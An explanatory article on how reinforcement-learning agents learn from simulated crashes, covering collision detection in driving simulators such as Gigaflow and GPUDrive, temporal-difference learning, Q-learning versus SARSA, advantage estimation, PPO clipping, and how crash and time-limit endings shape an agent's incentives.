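# Simulated failures and collisions in reinforcement learning, and what they teach agents

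## Why does an agent that learns by trial and error have to crash?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. Researchers use it to train programs that drive cars, fly drones and control walking robots. Nobody tells the program beforehand which actions are correct, so it has to find out by trying them, and for a machine that moves, a bad action often ends in a collision or a fall. Most of this learning takes place in simulators, programs that compute how a machine and its surroundings would move, because a crash there uses only computing time.

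### One car and its vocabulary

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained simulated cars on street scenes from a public dataset by the self-driving company Waymo. Each car had nine seconds to reach a given point in traffic.

The *agent* is the program that controls the car. Ten times a second it receives a description of its situation, the *state*, which consists of the car's speed, the position of the goal, and the road edges and other vehicles within 50 metres. (Strictly, this is only the visible part of the state, since other drivers' goals are hidden.) The agent responds with an *action*, one of 91 combinations of seven accelerations and thirteen steering angles. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. Here it is a small neural network with about 50,000 numbers that are adjusted during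 training. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to the end of the nine seconds.

After each action the simulator issues a *reward*. The car gets +1 for coming within two metres of its goal, −0.75 for a collision, −0.75 for leaving the road, and otherwise nothing. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, in which distant ones count for less:

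return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a goal fifty steps away adds about 0.6 to the return, and a crash twenty steps away subtracts about the same amount.

The last term is *exploration*, which means trying actions other than the one the agent currently rates best. The car explores because its policy outputs a probability for each of the 91 actions, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The car therefore occasionally takes an action that looks poor.

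### Why failure follows from the method

Before training, the network's weights are random, so it has no basis for preferring any of the 91 actions, and nothing in the state indicates that a hard left into a wall is worse than gentle braking. The car can learn how good an action is only from the reward it receives after acting. Suppose it has never used a particular steering angle, and its experience so far is equally consistent with that angle leading to the goal or under a lorry. Without other information, it must either risk a crash by trying the angle or risk missing the goal by avoiding it.

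An agent has to crash to learn only if it has no other source of knowledge. A programmer can write a rule to brake before obstacles, and a human driver can demonstrate a safe route. Both methods shift the trial and error to someone else or to an earlier time, and they work only in situations that the programmer or driver understands.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a theorem along these lines for agents far more general than a car. Their agent lives one unbroken life, with no restarts. They call it strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its performance approaches the best still possible:

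V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1

In this expression, h is everything that has happened to the agent so far, V* is the expected return of the best policy from that point on, and V^π is the expected return of the agent's own policy. Returns lie between 0 and 1 after rescaling. An agent with this guarantee can never permanently dismiss an option, because there is always some computable environment in which the neglected option is best. It therefore has to try everything infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues show that every conceivable event then either happens at some point or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. They apply this to the agent's own destruction: the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. For a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability would itself be a severe handicap, hence "incapacitated" in the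 title. The proof needs one assumption, that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, because the agent could stop exploring in an environment that offered one.

Engineers don't need a car to be optimal in every computable world, and the theorem does not say how many crashes a practical learner needs. It is more useful for what it shows about ordinary reinforcement learning theory, much of which assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under this assumption, called ergodicity, every mistake is recoverable. Real streets violate it, but a simulator satisfies it because someone built in a restart that returns the wrecked car to its starting point. For agents that get no restart, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves the exploring to a mentor, asks for help less and less often, and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor.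 This guarantee is modest, and it requires a mentor who can already get around without being destroyed. Other methods limit the number of crashes during training, but the agent still has to learn where the danger lies.

### The first stretch of training

At the start of training, the car chooses among its actions almost evenly. It holds the wheel straight on roughly one step in thirteen and speeds up or brakes at random. Its left and right turns partly cancel out, but a lane leaves little room for drift, and Cornelisse and colleagues report that their untrained cars frequently hit each other and the road edges. In their setup, a car keeps driving after a crash. In simulators that end the episode at a crash, most early attempts last only a few steps, so the agent repeatedly sees the start of a trip but rarely reaches its destination.

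How long this lasts depends on the task. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) tracked it in Gigaflow, a traffic simulator they built to train a policy by self-play, with copies of the policy controlling every car, cyclist and pedestrian on the map. At several points during training, they tested the policy in a scene where an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one.

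| Steps of training so far | Equivalent driving time (arithmetic) | Behaviour at the obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | about 1 year | cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | about 10 years | cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get past |
| 10 billion | about 95 years | cars from the left lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | about 950 years | all cars get past without incident |

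The driving times are calculated from the step length of 0.3 seconds. A person would learn to stay in the lane in far less than a year of continuous driving, but even a first-time driver has known since childhood that walls are hard and that moving things keep moving. The policy starts with none of this knowledge.

### What a simulator records as a crash

A simulated crash is only an entry that the simulator records when a test comes out positive. Fast traffic simulators use a test that takes very little computation. They treat each vehicle as a rectangle seen from above, called its bounding box, and record a collision when two boxes touch. Cornelisse and colleagues use this rule unchanged.

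Gigaflow uses a more careful version, which matters because its clock advances 0.3 seconds at a time. If two cars drive towards each other, each at 20 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 12 metres in one step, so two ordinary-sized cars could pass through each other between checks. The simulator therefore traces the path of each corner of one car relative to the other car, tests whether any of these lines crosses the other car's box, and then repeats the test with the cars swapped. It runs these tests on a flat map, then removes false collisions between cars on an overpass and cars underneath. To detect when a car leaves the road, it mainly tests whether the centre and four corners of the car's box are still on the road surface.

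These tests ignore everything that happens after the moment of contact. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that they detect collisions but do not simulate them, so there is no force, spin or injury. A scraped bumper and a head-on impact are treated alike, except that collisions at high speed carry an extra penalty. Some recorded failures are also false. Once the trained cars crashed very rarely, programming errors accounted for most of the collisions and road departures still logged. Most of the remaining road departures came from gaps in the map data, some of them less than a millimetre wide. The team had to watch videos to separate the bugs from the bad driving, and each round of repairs improved the policies.

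A walking robot needs a different kind of simulator. Its feet touch the ground at every step, so contact as such cannot count as failure, and its balance depends on how hard the ground pushes back. A physics engine computes that push. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of documentation behind one engine that robotics researchers use, starts from an equation of motion:

M·v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

M describes how the robot's mass is distributed over its joints, and v̇ is the acceleration of the joints. The term c combines gravity and the forces that arise from the robot's own motion, τ is the forces that the motors apply, and f is the forces at the points of contact, which Jᵀ converts into forces on the joints. Once the engine has f, it can calculate the acceleration with simple algebra, but f is hard to find. If the engine treats surfaces as perfectly hard and adds friction, finding f belongs to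 a class of problems that no known method always solves quickly. MuJoCo instead lets bodies sink into each other slightly, which turns the search for f into a convex optimisation problem that standard methods solve quickly and reliably. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes the same approach in another engine, which first detects the contacts, then solves for all the forces together once per step, and accepts small violations of the constraints in return for stability.

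A physics engine represents the impact only approximately. MuJoCo's developers describe hard and soft contact models as "different approximations to physical reality". The equation has no term for damage, so a simulated robot can fall on the same knee ten thousand times without wearing it out. Whether a fall has occurred can't be determined from the forces alone, so the designer has to define a fall, for instance as any contact between the torso and the ground.

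### The price of a crash, simulated and real

Gigaflow shows how cheap failure becomes when the simulator leaves out this much. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million kilometres at public cloud prices, which works out to less than $8,000 for the whole run. They also report a speed of 360,000 times real time, or 42 years of driving per hour, summed over all the cars in 38,400 parallel worlds with up to 150 vehicles each. Both this speed and the supply of crashes come from simulating so many cars at once. Each individual car probably runs slower than real time, since the simulator processes about 1.2 million car-steps per second and the policy seems to be steering some 2.6 million cars at once.

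Gigaflow gives its cars the positions and speeds of nearby traffic directly, while a real vehicle would have to work them out from camera images and other sensor data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that simulating those images as well would require considerably more computation.

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, crashed a real drone on purpose because they doubted that simulated images would prepare it to fly through cluttered rooms using only its camera. Drones trained in simulators, they observed, had so far flown mostly in empty corridors. Human demonstrations would not fill the gap, since people avoid obstacles when they can, and a network that learns from them never sees what the approach to a crash looks like. So the team put a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby model with a protective hull, in a room and had it take off, pick a random direction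 and fly straight until it hit something. The accelerometer recorded the moment of impact, and the drone then returned to its starting point and picked another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flying. The hulls were cheap and easy to replace, so the team could treat the cost of a crash as negligible.

The team labelled the first part of each flight's video as safe to continue and the last part before the impact as unsafe, discarded the middle, and trained a neural network to tell the two kinds of image apart. In flight, the network judged the left part, the whole and the right part of the camera image, and the drone went straight on or turned toward the side that looked more open. In a corridor with a glass door, it flew 27.9 metres on average before a collision, compared with 3.1 metres for a system that estimated depth from the image and 84 metres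 for people who steered by the same camera view. Depth estimation is unreliable around glass, but the network's training data included many collisions with it. In a hallway full of chairs, the drone flew further than the human pilots, averaging 86.9 metres against their 69.3. People did better in four of the six test environments, and the averages are rough because there were only five flights in each.

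Few researchers could repeat this drone experiment with anything heavier than a toy. Gigaflow simulates 40 hours of experience in less than half a second. The drone also probably did not need to crash to learn. According to the survey *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a later network that learned to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle in three directions flew 1.7 times as long without a collision, which suggests that distance measurements can largely replace crashes as training data.

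The survey classifies the 2017 method as supervised learning. Gandhi and colleagues decided in advance which pictures counted as the approach to a crash, and the network only had to imitate their labels. The simulated car, by contrast, gets a reward of −0.75 when it crashes and no indication of which earlier action was the mistake.

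## How does a crash change the agent's later choices?

When a car runs off the outside of a bend, the mistake was usually entering the bend too fast a second or two earlier. The agent receives the penalty only when the car reaches the road edge, and the last steering action before that may have made no difference. The *credit assignment problem* is the task of working out which actions led to a reward or penalty. Many learning algorithms handle it by training a forecast of future reward alongside the policy. Once the forecast for "fast, just before a bend" is low, the algorithm counts reaching that state against the actions that led there, whether or not the car crashes this time.

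### A forecast for every state

The forecast is the *value function*, V(s), which assumes that the agent keeps following its current policy:

V(s) = average return over attempts that continue from s

The agent has to estimate these averages from its own experience. *Temporal-difference learning* corrects the estimate after every single step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, scales each correction. The expression in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, usually written δ. It compares the old forecast for s with a forecast made one step later, after the agent has received r and reached s′. If the later forecast is lower, the update lowers V(s).

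In this example, a road has three states in a row, A, B and C, with a wall after C. The agent always drives forward, and hitting the wall gives a reward of −1 and ends the attempt. All values start at 0, the discount γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent updates the values in the order it passes the states.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After attempt 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
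| After attempt 2 | 0 | −0.225 | −0.75 |
| After attempt 3 | −0.101 | −0.45 | −0.875 |
| After attempt 10 | −0.766 | −0.890 | −0.999 |
| In the long run | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 |

On the first attempt, the steps from A to B and from B to C bring no reward and lead to states valued at 0, so V(A) and V(B) don't change. V(C) moves halfway to −1 because the learning rate is 0.5. On the second attempt, the step from B leads to a state valued at −0.5, so V(B) moves halfway to 0.9 × (−0.5). V(A) first changes on the third attempt. The negative value spreads back one state per attempt, so in a simulator with ten steps per second, it would take about twenty crashes to reach a state two seconds before the wall.

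The order of the updates causes part of this slowness. If the agent stored the attempt and updated the states backwards from the crash, V(A) would reach −0.101 after a single attempt. An agent can also learn without intermediate forecasts by waiting until the attempt ends, adding up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and moving that state's value towards the sum. In the example, this makes the targets for A, B and C −0.81, −0.9 and −1 from the first attempt on.

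Learning from full returns suits this example only because every attempt ends the same way. In traffic, the return also depends on what the agent and other drivers do afterwards, so a sensible action can get a terrible return because someone else runs a red light ten seconds later. Suppose that the agent has been in C eight times and crashed twice. Only one of those visits came through B, and it ended in a crash. Full returns would put the value of B at −0.9 from that one attempt. Temporal-difference learning, if it goes over the same eight records until its estimates settle, gives C a value of −0.25 and B a value of 0.9 × (−0.25) = −0.225. If the danger in C does not depend on how the agent got there, −0.225 is the better forecast because it draws on all eight visits.

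### Whose mistakes the forecast includes

The agent on the road to the wall had only one action. If it can also choose "stop", which ends the attempt with a reward of 0 in any of the three states, it needs a value for each action. This value, Q(s,a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Two classic algorithms learn these values with almost the same update, but they differ in how a crash changes the values of earlier actions.

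Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action in the next state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value among the actions available in s′. After the first crash, driving forward in C has a negative value, but stopping there is still worth 0, so the maximum for C is 0. The update therefore adds no penalty for driving from B to C. However often the agent hits the wall, driving forward in B keeps its value of 0, and only driving forward in C has a negative value.

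SARSA takes its name from the five items in its update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. It replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent really takes next, even if that action was a random one:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Suppose the agent has learned that stopping is better but still drives forward on one visit in ten to explore. SARSA's values take these exploratory steps into account. Over many attempts, its value for driving forward settles around −1 in C, 0.9 × 0.1 × (−1) = −0.09 in B, and −0.008 in A. These numbers are small, but stopping is worth 0, so the SARSA agent comes to prefer stopping in all three states. The Q-learning agent has no preference in A or B, because its values assume that it will always choose the best action from the next step on.

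In Sutton and Barto's classic cliff-walking experiment, an agent has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal square, and the squares directly between the two form a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 points for a step into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. Future rewards are not discounted. Nine times out of ten, the agent takes the action it currently rates highest. Otherwise, it moves up, down, left or right at random.

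Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the cliff's edge, while SARSA learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. During training, the Q-learning agent falls more often and collects fewer points per attempt, even though it has learned the correct values for the best route. The agent moves at random 10% of the time, and one in four random moves goes over the cliff, so each square along the edge carries a 2.5% risk of a fall, or about 22% over ten squares. At 100 points per fall, the agent loses far more on average than it would by taking a detour of a few steps.

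SARSA stays back from the edge because its own random steps could take it over. If the experimenter gradually reduces those steps to zero, both methods end up on the route along the edge. But if gusts of wind occasionally blew the agent over, falling would be a possible result of moving along the edge. Both methods would learn this from the states that follow each move, and Q-learning would keep its distance too.

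The maximum in Q-learning's update can also make a dangerous state look safer than it is. Suppose C offered ten evasive manoeuvres, each of which loses 0.1 on average, and the agent had tried each only a few times with mixed results. Some of the estimates would be above zero by luck, and the update would use the highest, so it would overestimate C's value. Further attempts correct the error, but until then the agent keeps driving into C.

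### From a poor forecast to a less likely action

A Q-learning agent changes its behaviour by comparing the values of its actions. *Policy-gradient* methods instead adjust the policy's action probabilities directly. For this purpose, the return alone is a poor guide. If a car is already skidding towards a wall, every action has a bad return, and the useful information is which of them makes the outcome less bad than usual. The *advantage* of an action measures this:

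A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action with an advantage of zero does exactly as well as the policy does on average from that state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, argue that an update should make better-than-average actions more probable and worse-than-average actions less probable, and that weighting by the advantage achieves this with close to the least possible noise. The update follows the policy gradient g:

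g = average over recent steps of ∇log π(a|s) · Â

In this formula, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to shift the network's weights to raise that probability. Â is an estimate of the advantage. If the action did worse than expected, Â is negative, which reverses the shift and makes the action less probable. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the combined probability of the other actions rises by the same amount.

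The estimate Â can come from the temporal-difference error. If the value function is accurate, δ equals the advantage on average. Schulman and colleagues' method, *generalized advantage estimation*, also counts the errors at later steps, with shrinking weights:

Â at step t = δₜ + (γλ)·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly an error affects the actions before it. On the first attempt on the road to the wall, all values were 0 and the errors at A, B and C were 0, 0 and −1. With λ at 0, only the action in C gets any blame. With λ at 1, the three actions get −0.81, −0.9 and −1, as with full returns. At 0.95, a common setting, they get −0.73, −0.86 and −1, so the action in A gets some blame from the first crash. Gigaflow also sets λ to 0.95, with a discount of 0.999. Its steps last 0.3 seconds, so an unexpected collision counts at 35% of its size for the action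 six seconds earlier and at 4% for the action eighteen seconds earlier.

These weights depend only on time, so at first they penalize careless and careful actions alike. The value function gradually separates the two. Suppose that B has an exit which the policy nearly always takes, so V(B) is about 0, and that C has no exit and a value of −1. If the agent misses the exit and drives into C, the error at that step is 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9, before the agent hits the wall. The crash that follows produces an error of −1 − (−1) = 0. The action in B therefore gets an advantage of −0.9, and the action in C, where no action could prevent the crash, gets 0. The step from A to B still receives some of the penalty on this attempt, but over many attempts the successful exits from B cancel it.

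This all depends on a reasonably accurate value function, which the agent lacks at the start of training. Schulman and colleagues point out that a λ below 1 distorts the update only when the value function is inaccurate. They consider this distortion more harmful than noise, because more data averages out noise, but distorted updates can lead to a poor policy however much data the agent collects. They used this method to train simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run, and a two-legged robot to stand up from the ground. The two-legged robots needed the equivalent of one to two weeks of real-time experience.

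### How far one batch of crashes can move a policy

Gigaflow trains its cars with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes PPO as one of the most popular algorithms that learn from data the current policy has just produced. In each round, many copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, and the program estimates the advantage of every action they took. It then trains the policy on this batch several times and starts the next round with fresh data. At the same time, it trains the value function by reducing the squared difference between each forecast and an estimate of the return that followed.

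The value estimates resemble SARSA's more than Q-learning's because the data comes from the policy itself, including its random actions. If a car's policy still has a 2% chance of swerving when it passes close to a lorry, that risk lowers the estimated value of driving close to lorries. In self-play, the other cars also sample their actions from a policy, so the estimate includes the risk that they swerve too.

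Training several times on the same batch saves simulation, but it can wreck a policy. The advantages describe how actions compared under the old policy, and they become less reliable the further the new policy moves away from it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore introduced a limit. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. For each recorded action, PPO maximises

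min( ρ·Â , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with its nearest end. A typical ε is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the policy chose a hard left with a probability of 10%, the car crashed, and the action got a negative advantage. Training on this crash can lower the probability to 8%, but below that the clipped objective no longer changes, so the crash has no further effect. If the next round brings another such crash, the limit moves to 6.4%, and getting below 1% takes eleven rounds. The limit applies only to decreases here, so if training on other samples raised the probability to 15%, the full correction would still apply. The probability can also fall past the limit, because all actions share the same weights and an update for one can shift another. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes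 clipping as removing the incentive to leave the range, which only approximates a true constraint.

Schulman and colleagues tested the effect on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that an untrained random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any limit, it was −0.39, which is worse than no training. Most of that drop came from extremely low scores on one task, a two-legged running machine called HalfCheetah. The experiment did not single out crashes, but it shows why engineers accept slow learning from each one, since a bad batch of data can teach an agent to avoid a mistake while damaging much of its other behavior.

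### Why an expected crash teaches little

In the first example, hitting the wall gave a reward of −1 on every attempt, but the temporal-difference error at C was −1 on the first attempt, −0.5 on the second and −0.25 on the third. By the tenth, it was about −0.002. The agent had almost nothing left to learn from the crash because the value function already predicted it.

For a policy that can choose, the consequences are easiest to see in numbers. Take state C again, where driving forward gives −1 and stopping gives 0, and suppose that the value function is accurate. Let p be the probability that the policy drives forward. The value of C is then −p, so driving forward has an advantage of −1 + p and stopping has an advantage of p. A network computes p from a score for driving forward, and each visit to C shifts this score. Averaged over the two actions, the policy gradient for the score is

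p·(1 − p)·(−1 + p) + (1 − p)·(−p)·p = −p·(1 − p)

| Probability of driving forward | Advantage of driving forward | Advantage of stopping | Average effect of a visit on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| 10% | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.09 |
| 1% | −0.99 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

An agent that crashes 99 times out of 100 learns almost nothing from each crash. It learns from the one time it stops, because the result is far better than the forecast. If the probability of stopping were exactly zero, the agent could hit the wall forever without changing its behaviour. An agent must therefore explore to escape a known danger as well as to discover an unknown one. To encourage this, many PPO programs, including Gigaflow's, add an entropy bonus, a small term in the objective that rewards the policy for varying its choices.

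At the other end of the table, a crash is a large surprise and the agent learns a great deal from it, but it happens on only one visit in a hundred. A well-trained car is normally in this situation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that ordinary straight-line driving came to dominate the data as training went on. The value function predicted these stretches well, so most samples had advantages near zero and contributed almost nothing to the update. Gigaflow discards most of these near-zero samples before training, which is one of several ways to give the rare crashes more weight.

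### How trained networks respond to an altered scene

A table with three entries could hold the values of A, B and C, but a car's speed and position vary continuously, so it almost never meets the same state twice. The value function and the policy therefore both have to be networks that give sensible outputs even for states they have not seen. When training lowers the value of one fast approach to a junction, it changes weights that the network also uses for other junctions. Researchers have to test the trained networks to find out how well the lower value generalises to those junctions.

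Gigaflow trains two separate networks of about three million weights each, one for the policy and one for the value function. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues changed one thing at a time in a traffic scene and recorded how the networks' outputs changed. To test the value network, they placed a car at every position on a stretch of map, facing along the nearest lane, and recorded the value at each position. Near a sharp corner, the value was lower when the car was going faster. They then added another vehicle moving at 36 km/h. When the car was stationary, the values were low in front of this vehicle, where it was about to hit the car. As the car's speed increased, the low values shifted to the area behind the vehicle, where the car was about to hit it, and they fell further as the difference in speed grew.

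A second test used two scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The team removed the other road users one by one and measured how much the value and the probabilities of the car's actions changed. The two networks did not always respond to the same road users. For instance, a car speeding toward a line of vehicles waiting at a red light can lower the value for a driver in the line without changing that driver's actions, because the driver can do nothing useful. A car parked only a few metres away in a parking lot could have little effect on either network.

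The policy also adapted to what other vehicles did. The team scripted a nearby vehicle either to continue at a constant speed or to do something else, and left the rest of the scene unchanged. The policy changed lanes when the vehicle cut in aggressively, overtook when the vehicle ahead stopped, and turned left across oncoming traffic only if the oncoming vehicle gave way. It briefly moved into the oncoming lane when a tailgater accelerated towards it. In another scene, an obstruction 156 metres ahead on the car's usual route made it take a different route, and the value fell on the stretches of road that the obstruction affected. Reacting this early is consistent with the discount of 0.999, under which a penalty one minute away still counts at 82% of its size.

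Only one element of the scene changed at a time, so that element must have caused the change in output. The networks therefore respond, before any contact, to the combination of speed, distance and direction that makes a crash likely. In this sense they anticipate danger, which is consistent with a penalty spreading backward. However, the evidence consists of selected scenes and does not include a count of how often the networks respond wrongly.

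A low value also does not necessarily mean danger. The value function predicts the whole return, which in Gigaflow includes rewards for reaching goals and penalties for uncomfortable acceleration and for crossing a stop line at a red light. The obstruction 156 metres ahead lowered the value, but it would have done so even if it only made the drive longer. Imminent collisions are clearer cases, because a few seconds' delay could hardly explain such a pattern around a moving vehicle. But the value network does not control the car. It shares no weights with the policy and is used only to train it, so an accurate prediction of a crash does not make the car brake, and only tests of the policy can show whether the car avoids danger.

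These tests do not show whether the networks understand what a crash is. A network that has only learned which arrangements of moving rectangles precede a penalty would pass them just as well as one with some idea of solid objects and damage. Telling the two apart would require a scene in which the usual signs of danger do not match the actual danger, such as one with an empty cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size in the road. Gigaflow cannot be used for this test because it represents every fixed obstacle as a stationary vehicle.

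## What should the simulator do when a crash happens?

In the example of the road to the wall, every crash ended the attempt, but the learning method doesn't require this. The simulator could have let the car drive on past the wall, and the value of C would then have included every reward the car collected afterwards. A crash therefore reduces the agent's total reward by the penalty plus any later rewards the agent can no longer collect.

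### Ignore, stop or remove

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their cars in GPUDrive, a simulator that offers three settings for a crash. "Ignore" lets the car drive on, "stop" leaves it where it crashed, and "remove" takes it off the road and ends its episode.

If the simulator ignores crashes, a car that scrapes the road edge in the first second still experiences the other eight seconds. It sees junctions, other drivers and sometimes the goal, even when it can hardly steer. Cornelisse and colleagues consider this variety the main advantage. Many of the situations are useless, though, because a car that has left the road can wander through places where no competent driver would be, and exploring them takes time. The value function can also underestimate future rewards. A car that acts at random hits something far more often than it reaches its goal, so its early rewards are mostly negative,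 and it may learn to stay still. Cornelisse and colleagues advise making the entropy bonus large enough that the cars explore and reach some goals early on.

Stopping the car comes closest to what happens on a real road. The other cars have to steer around the wreck, which makes the task harder while most of them still cannot hold a lane. The crashed car's actions have no effect for the rest of the nine seconds, so it presumably learns little from that time.

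Removing a crashed car is the simplest rule, but most untrained cars crash within ten steps, so the early data rarely goes beyond the first second of the trip. Each finished episode also requires a reset, and the frequent resets early in training make GPUDrive simulate fewer steps per second. A policy trained in a simulator that removes wrecks may behave unrealistically in one where wrecks stay on the road.

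Cornelisse and colleagues chose to ignore crashes in both training and testing, and one of the car's inputs indicates whether it is currently in a collision. Even under this lenient rule, only 0.44% of the vehicles in an average unseen scene collided after training on 10,000 scenes. They list practical warnings about the three settings but don't compare them experimentally, so their comparison doesn't show which setting trains the best drivers.

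### Which risks are worth taking

The settings also change which risks are worth taking. In the reward function of Cornelisse and colleagues, reaching the goal adds 1 and a collision subtracts 0.75. The returns below are undiscounted and assume that nobody runs into a stationary car.

| | Crash ignored, with penalty | Car removed, with penalty | Car removed, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal without a crash | +1 | +1 | +1 |
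| Crashes once on the way | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving beats standing still if the crash probability is | anything, even 100% | below 57% | below 100% |

In the first column, a car that crashes once and then reaches its goal still does better than a car that never moves. The penalties can add up, so a second collision would bring the return down to −0.5. In the second column, an attempt with crash probability p has an expected return of

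(1 − p)·1 + p·(−0.75) = 1 − 1.75p

which is positive as long as p is below 1/1.75, or 57%. In the third column, the expected return is 1 − p, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. A car that the simulator stops instead of removing has the same incentives as a removed car, provided that the simulator charges the penalty only once.

These numbers don't predict how often a trained car will crash. Under all three rules, a trip without a crash gets a higher reward than a trip with one, so training favours a safe route when the car can find one. The differences between the rules matter when driving safely makes a car less likely to arrive. Some cars in the Waymo scenes have so far to go that they try to squeeze past others to arrive within nine seconds, and Cornelisse and colleagues report more collisions and road departures in these scenes. If the simulator ignores crashes, a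 manoeuvre that is certain to cause one collision still increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of arriving by more than 75 percentage points. The same manoeuvre can never increase the reward if the simulator removes crashed cars, because the car does not arrive.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.99, which shifts these thresholds. If the goal is fifty steps away and a crash happens after twenty, the discounted goal reward and crash penalty are about equal in size, so a car that crashes once and drives on earns almost the same return as a car that stands still. If the simulator removes crashed cars, the break-even crash probability falls from 57% to about 50%. Discounting makes the agent more cautious here only because the crash comes well before the goal.

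### Why removal counts as a penalty

The temporal-difference error shows why removal can deter crashes even without a negative reward. If the car drives on after a collision, the error is

δ = −0.75 + γV(s′) − V(s)

and since the car's prospects are about as good after the crash as before, V(s′) and V(s) nearly cancel out. The error is close to −0.75. If the simulator removes the car, there is no next state, and the program replaces V(s′) with 0:

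δ = −0.75 − V(s)

A car that was nearly certain to reach its goal had a value of almost 1, so its error is about −1.75. Without any collision penalty, the error would still be about −1, a stronger signal than the explicit penalty gives when the car keeps driving after the crash.

This implicit penalty grows as the agent improves. An untrained car with a 2% chance of reaching its goal loses only 0.02 in expected reward when it is removed from the road, so removal alone hardly affects its behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues see a benefit in this. With no penalties, the value function cannot become too pessimistic, and most early advantages are zero. On such small maps, a car will almost inevitably reach its goal by accident if the cars explore enough. The actions that led there become more probable, and from then on the car has expected reward to lose in a crash.

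The implicit penalty also depends on the other rewards in the task. A robot that earns a bonus for every second it stays upright loses all future bonuses when it falls. If the remaining rewards are mostly negative, V(s) is below zero and ending the episode improves the return, so an agent may learn to crash early.

### Why a time limit is different from a crash

Simulators also end episodes because time is up. Programs often treat this ending like a crash and set the value of whatever comes next to zero. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is wrong whenever the limit exists only for the convenience of training. A crashed car has no future rewards, but a car that is driving safely when the clock runs out would have gone on collecting them. They therefore give the update for a state's value two different targets:

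- after a crash or another ending that belongs to the task, the target is r
- after every other step, including the last one before a time limit, the target is r + γV(s′)

For example, suppose a car earns 0.01 per step for driving safely and the discount factor is 0.99. The value of safe driving is then 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. When an episode reaches its time limit, the correct target is 0.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 1, which matches that value. If the program treats the timeout as a crash, it leaves out the future rewards and the target is only 0.01, even though the car is on an ordinary stretch of road. On other visits to the same stretch the episode continues, so the network receives conflicting targets and learns an inaccurate average.

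The error gets worse as the agent improves. At first, most of a walking robot's episodes end in a fall, so the time limit hardly matters. Once the robot can stay upright, most of its episodes run to the limit, and the program more often mistakes the limit for a real ending. Pardo and colleagues compared the two treatments on simulated walking machines. With the corrected target, a one-legged hopper trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a small grid world, enlarging an agent's replay buffer, its store of past experience, had made learning much worse, and the correction almost eliminated this effect.

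A time limit can also be part of the task, in which case Pardo and colleagues set the future value to zero and add the remaining time to the agent's input. Their trained hopper then throws itself forward just before the end, gaining some extra distance and falling too late to lose any reward. This is sensible in a race, but dangerous if the machine is supposed to keep going.

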